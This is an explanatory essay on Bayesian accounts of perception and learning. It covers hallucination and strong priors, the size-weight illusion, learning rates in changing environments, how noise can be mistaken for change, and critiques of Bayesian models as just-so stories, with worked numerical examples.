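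The study mainly tested whether pictures of spiders would lead people to report more nonexistent tones than pictures of flowers, since some theorists think that threat makes priors rigid. Overall they did not. Among people who were more afraid of spiders, false reports seemed to rise sooner and then fell as the tones became rarer. Martin and colleagues suggest that threat made these people learn and unlearn faster, but they thought of this explanation after seeing the data. In this task the picture was frightening and the falsely heard tone was neutral, whereas when someone hallucinates a frightening voice, the hallucination itself is frightening. The researchers had first tried to make people see nonexistent spiders after hearing a tone, but failed.

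The evidence also links strong priors more closely to hallucinations than to schizophrenia. *Multisensory perceptual and causal inference is largely preserved in medicated post-acute individuals* reports that studies comparing patients with healthy people have not consistently found that patients rely too much on priors, and that some found the opposite. It is also unclear which prior matters. According to *Hallucination Proneness is Linked to Over-Reliance on Internal Priors for Noisy Speech* (2026), some studies suggest that hallucination-prone people expect to hear speech in noise, rather than giving extra weight to what an experimenter has just taught them.

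### The smaller box feels heavier

In the size-weight illusion, perception seems to move away from the prior, not towards it as in the light and motion examples. Suppose someone lifts two boxes of the same material, one large and one small, that both weigh 500 grams. They expect the large one to weigh more, say 600 grams against 400. With a gain of 0.5, the gardener's rule predicts that the large box will feel like 550 grams and the small one like 450, but the small box feels heavier. Some researchers have therefore called the illusion "anti-Bayesian".

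An old explanation was that people lift the large box with too much force and the small one with too little, and feel the difference. *A mass-density model can account for the size-weight illusion* describes how this fails because people adjust their force to the real weights after a few lifts, but the illusion stays the same. It also persists when people know that the weights are equal. *Size, weight, and expectations* reports that people can unlearn the illusion only with prolonged training. It also describes the most common explanation, that people judge weight relative to what they expected. This accounts for the direction of the illusion, but it implies that a person feels something like the prediction error itself, not a best estimate that takes the error into account.

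Peters, Ma and Shams (2016) argue in *The Size-Weight Illusion is not anti-Bayesian after all* that earlier models left out density. In their Bayesian model, the observer compares competing hypotheses about which object is denser and uses the result to estimate the weights. Evidence that the small box is denser than the large one can then make the small box feel heavier.

Bays (2024), in *Weight illusions explained by efficient coding based on correlated natural statistics*, changed the model of the measurement rather than the hypotheses. If the nervous system has limited resources, it should represent common combinations of size and weight more precisely than rare ones. The resulting noise is uneven, which can bias a Bayesian estimate away from the prior. Bays also tested a separate consequence of this idea and found that the precision of people's weight judgments varied with both mass and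 volume, in line with how the two go together in everyday objects. This makes the explanation more convincing than one that only reproduces a known illusion.

Neither reply has ended the argument. *The size-weight illusion and beyond* (2025) proposes another model of perceived weight. A related illusion is harder still to treat as an estimate of weight. In *“Impossible” Somatosensation and the (Ir)rationality of Perception*, a study from Chaz Firestone's group, people lifted a heavy box on its own and then together with two light boxes of the same size. The heavy box felt heavier alone than all three did together. An account based on density can predict the direction of this effect, because the stack is bigger and less dense than the heavy box. But no object can weigh more than a group that includes it, so the two impressions cannot both be estimates of weight from one coherent model.

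### How much to learn from a surprise

The gain also controls learning. If the greenhouse had a constant but unknown temperature, the gardener's gain would be 0.1 for the first reading, 0.05 for the eleventh and 0.01 for the ninety-first, because each reading adds less to what the gardener already knows. This is right only while the temperature stays constant. If someone installs a heater on the hundredth day, the gardener needs to quickly forget most of the earlier readings.

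*Learning in Volatile Environments with the Bayes Factor Surprise* (Liakoni, Modirshanechi and colleagues, 2019) works out how far an ideal learner should do so. In its example, a friend comes to a coffee shop every day after work. Her arrival time varies a little around a stable average until a new bridge opens, after which she comes earlier. The person waiting for her doesn't know about the bridge and sees only when she arrives.

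In their model, the hidden average has a fixed chance, p, of changing each day, and when it changes it takes a new value at random from the original prior. The exact Bayesian update is then a mixture:

new belief = (1 − γ) × old belief updated as usual + γ × fresh start

The fresh start is what someone would believe after seeing only the latest arrival. The mixing weight, γ, is

γ = mS / (1 + mS), where m = p / (1 − p)

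S is the Bayes factor surprise of the latest arrival, P₀(o) / P(o). Before the friend arrives, the odds that something has changed are m. Multiplying m by S gives the odds once her arrival time is known, and γ is those odds expressed as a probability.

Suppose she normally arrives at about 6.00, and one day she arrives at 5.40. If the probability of that time is 0.09 under the original prior and 0.005 under the current belief, then S is 18. Suppose also that the usual update would move her expected arrival to 5.59, while a fresh start would put it at 5.42.

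| Believed chance of a change | γ | Expected arrival tomorrow |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day in 10 | 0.67 | 5.48 |
| 1 day in 100 | 0.15 | 5.56 |
| Never | 0 | 5.59 |

All three observers see the same arrival and get the same value of S, but they learn different amounts from it because they hold different beliefs about how often the world changes. If changes really come once in a hundred days, the first observer will overreact every time the friend happens to leave work early. The second observer is only slightly slower to learn. If the friend arrives at 5.40 again the next day, and the fresh start gives that time a probability of 0.3 while the old belief now gives it 0.01, the odds of a change rise from about 0.2 to more than 5. The third observer will take weeks to adjust to the bridge.

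Liakoni and colleagues write that surprise can be seen as a measure of how far the agent's belief differs from reality. Their formula doesn't support this, because both probabilities in S are the agent's own. An early arrival by chance gives the same S as one due to a bridge. The result is also exact only if changes happen the way the model assumes. If the friend alternates between two routes, someone who starts afresh at every switch will keep relearning two arrival times they already know.

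### Do people adjust their learning?

People learn faster when things change more often. Timothy Behrens and colleagues tested this in 2007 with a task in which participants repeatedly chose between two options for a reward. In one phase the better option stayed the same, and in the other it switched every 30 or 40 trials. Participants gave recent outcomes more weight during the changeable phase, much like a Bayesian learner that continually estimates the rate of change.

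In a 2010 study, Matthew Nassar and colleagues used a task, described by Modirshanechi and colleagues, in which people try to predict the next number in a series drawn from a bell curve whose mean occasionally jumps. They found that an outcome changed people's predictions more when it was further from what they had predicted, and less when they had already seen many similar outcomes. People differed considerably, and a simplified Bayesian model could account for many of these differences by supposing that each person had their own belief about how often jumps occur, like the three observers in the coffee shop.

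This fits a model in which people learn sensibly from their own assumptions, but in 2012 the same group found that learning can also depend on things unrelated to the evidence. A change of sound altered the size of people's pupils, and with it how much they learned from the next number, even though the sound carried no information about whether the mean had jumped. The system that adjusts learning seems to respond to arousal in general, and unrelated events can trigger it.

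### Noise mistaken for change

Payam Piray and Nathaniel Daw pointed out in 2021 that most of this research varied how fast the world changes and focused less on how noisy observations are. Faster change and more noise both make observations more variable, but they should have opposite effects on learning. A learner should give recent observations more weight when the world changes quickly, because they are the best guide, but give each observation less weight when observations are noisy, because each is less informative.

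In the greenhouse example, a learner can mistake thermometer noise for drift in the temperature. Suppose the temperature now drifts by a daily change with a variance of 1, and a better thermometer has a noise variance of 4. The difference between consecutive days' readings then has a variance of 1 + 4 + 4 = 9. A gardener who believes the noise variance is 1 can explain the same 9 by assuming the drift has a variance of 7.

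| | Knows the noise variance | Takes the noise variance to be 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Inferred variance of daily drift | 1 | 7 |
| Long-run gain | 0.39 | 0.89 |
| Mean squared error | 1.6 | 3.2 |
| Long-run gain if the noise variance rises to 9 | 0.28 | 0.95 |

The mistaken gardener's errors are twice as large. Worse, this gardener trusts the thermometer more when it deteriorates, because the extra variation in its readings looks like faster change in the temperature.

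The mistake shows in the order of the day-to-day differences, not in their size. Noise makes a reading jump and then fall back, while a real change lasts. With a noise variance of 4, successive differences have a correlation of −0.44, but the mistaken gardener's model predicts only −0.11. A learner can therefore separate noise from change by checking whether jumps persist, but this takes many observations and requires tracking how successive differences are related.

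Piray and Daw built a model that estimates changeability and noise together, and used it to reinterpret earlier findings. For example, anxious people adjust their learning less than others do when the world becomes more changeable. Researchers had attributed this to difficulty judging change. Simulations showed that it could equally come from a failure to recognise noise, which would lead anxious people to mistake chance events for signs of change.

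In 2024 the same two researchers reported large experiments that varied both quantities. On the whole, participants learned faster when the hidden cause moved more and slower when observations were noisier, without being told which was which. So people can make the distinction, at least in a simple prediction task. Powers and colleagues had found that participants with psychosis, whether or not they heard voices, were slower to recognise that the link between checkerboard and tone was becoming less stable. In the model, then, an overly strong prior and a poor sense of change are separate faults, and only the first was associated with hearing tones that were not there.

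### Can the right prior explain anything?

Many of these explanations work by finding a prior that would make people's errors reasonable. The psychologists Jeffrey Bowers and Colin Davis complained in 2012 that this is too easy, because a theorist who has already seen the data can choose the prior, the likelihood and the rule that turns a posterior into a response. They called the results "just-so stories", after Kipling's tales of how animals got their features.

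They are right about a single observation. Suppose the gardener reads 26 °C on the thermometer and says the greenhouse is at 30 °C. With a gain of 0.5, a prior mean of 34 °C explains this answer exactly, and for any other answer, some other prior mean would do the same.

But a theorist who keeps the same prior and gain must then make further predictions. The gardener should say 27 °C after a reading of 20, and 33 °C after a reading of 32. If the thermometer becomes less reliable, all the answers should move closer to 34 °C. Such a theory can be shown to be wrong only when the theorist fixes the assumptions in one situation and uses them in another.

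By this standard, the motion model does fairly well. Weiss and colleagues report that no value of their free parameter would make the model predict that people see the motion of a thin rhombus more accurately than that of a fat one, or of a faint rhombus more accurately than that of a bold one, so either result would have refuted it. They also suggest a stricter test. If each person has a single value of the parameter, the people who most underestimate the speed of faint patterns should also make the largest errors about direction. Researchers could also measure how fast things usually move in natural scenes instead of assuming a prior that fits.

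Theorists still have other choices to make. Weiss and colleagues assumed that people perceive the most probable motion, while Adams and colleagues assumed that people pick a shape at random in proportion to its posterior probability. Each assumption fit the data it was meant for, but a theorist who can switch between them has an extra way to explain away a failed prediction.

The charge is stronger in psychiatry. *Errors or Adaptations?* (2026) describes how supporters of predictive processing attribute some conditions to priors that are too precise and others to sensory errors that are too precise. A student with autism or ADHD, for instance, might register the faint sound of a tennis ball ten storeys below a library as a violation of the expected quiet. For hallucinations, researchers have proposed both priors that are too weak and priors that are too strong. Powers and colleagues suggest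 that both could be true at different levels of the perceptual hierarchy. That is possible, but hardly any result would count against the theory unless someone says in advance which level should show which fault.

In *Refining mechanistic models of hallucinations for enhanced translatability*, Buck, Iigaya and Horga (2025) accept that theories of hallucination, including some of their own earlier work, are too loosely specified. To be worth testing, they argue, a model must explain why people prone to hallucinations more often report signals that are absent, why they do so with high confidence, and why hallucinations increase with dopamine activity in the striatum, a region deep in the brain. One version of the strong-prior theory, in which priors are rigid because people learn slowly, does not meet these conditions.

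Buck and colleagues also want experiments that test rival theories against each other. Someone in a noisy station might think they hear their name because they expect it, or might decide that they heard it because they want it to be true. Researchers have mostly tested theories based on expectation with tasks about expectation, and theories based on reward with tasks about reward, so few experiments could have shown one theory failing where the other succeeds.

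Defenders of Bayesian psychology usually answer critics like Bowers and Davis by distinguishing the general framework from the particular models, which experiments can refute. Andrews makes the same distinction for the free-energy principle. This is a fair defence of the models, but it also means that their successes support the framework less than its supporters sometimes suggest.

### Vaguer predictions

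An agent can also avoid prediction errors by making less detailed predictions. Kwisthout, Bekkering and van Rooij, in *To be precise, the details don't matter*, describe an observer who sees a colleague leave the office with a coffee mug. The observer predicts that the colleague will go to the coffee machine, but the colleague turns towards the sink. The observer could remove the error by broadening the prediction to "activities related to coffee making", which include washing a mug. The observer could also remove it by noticing that the mug is dirty and adding that detail to the hypothesis, and would then predict the sink next time. The observer learns something about colleagues and mugs only by adding detail.

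The spread of a bell curve describes its uncertainty well, but the uncertainty of a prediction about categories also depends on how finely the agent divides them. Kwisthout and colleagues, who measure uncertainty by entropy, give the example of a fluttering thing that could be one of three birds or two butterflies. The table also shows the surprisal if the thing turns out to be a robin.

| | Probability of a robin | Entropy over five species | Surprisal of "robin" | Entropy over bird or butterfly | Surprisal of "bird" |
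|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure | 0.20 | 2.30 bits | 2.32 bits | 1.00 bit | 0.89 bits |
| Confident | 0.91 | 0.61 bits | 0.14 bits | 0.29 bits | 0.07 bits |

In each row, the less detailed prediction leads to less surprise. It also provides less information when it is right, since someone who correctly predicts "bird" still doesn't know which bird. Kwisthout and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between being right and learning something useful, and say it is an open question how the brain balances the two. They guess that young children begin with less detailed predictions because their models are still immature.

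Coarse predictions can also hide a mistake. Suppose a birdwatcher has swapped two of the species, and so gives a probability of 0.91 to a nightingale and 0.01 to a robin. When a robin appears, its surprisal is 6.6 bits if the birdwatcher predicts species, but only the usual 0.07 bits if the prediction is just "bird or butterfly". With the coarser prediction, the birdwatcher can go years without noticing the mix-up.
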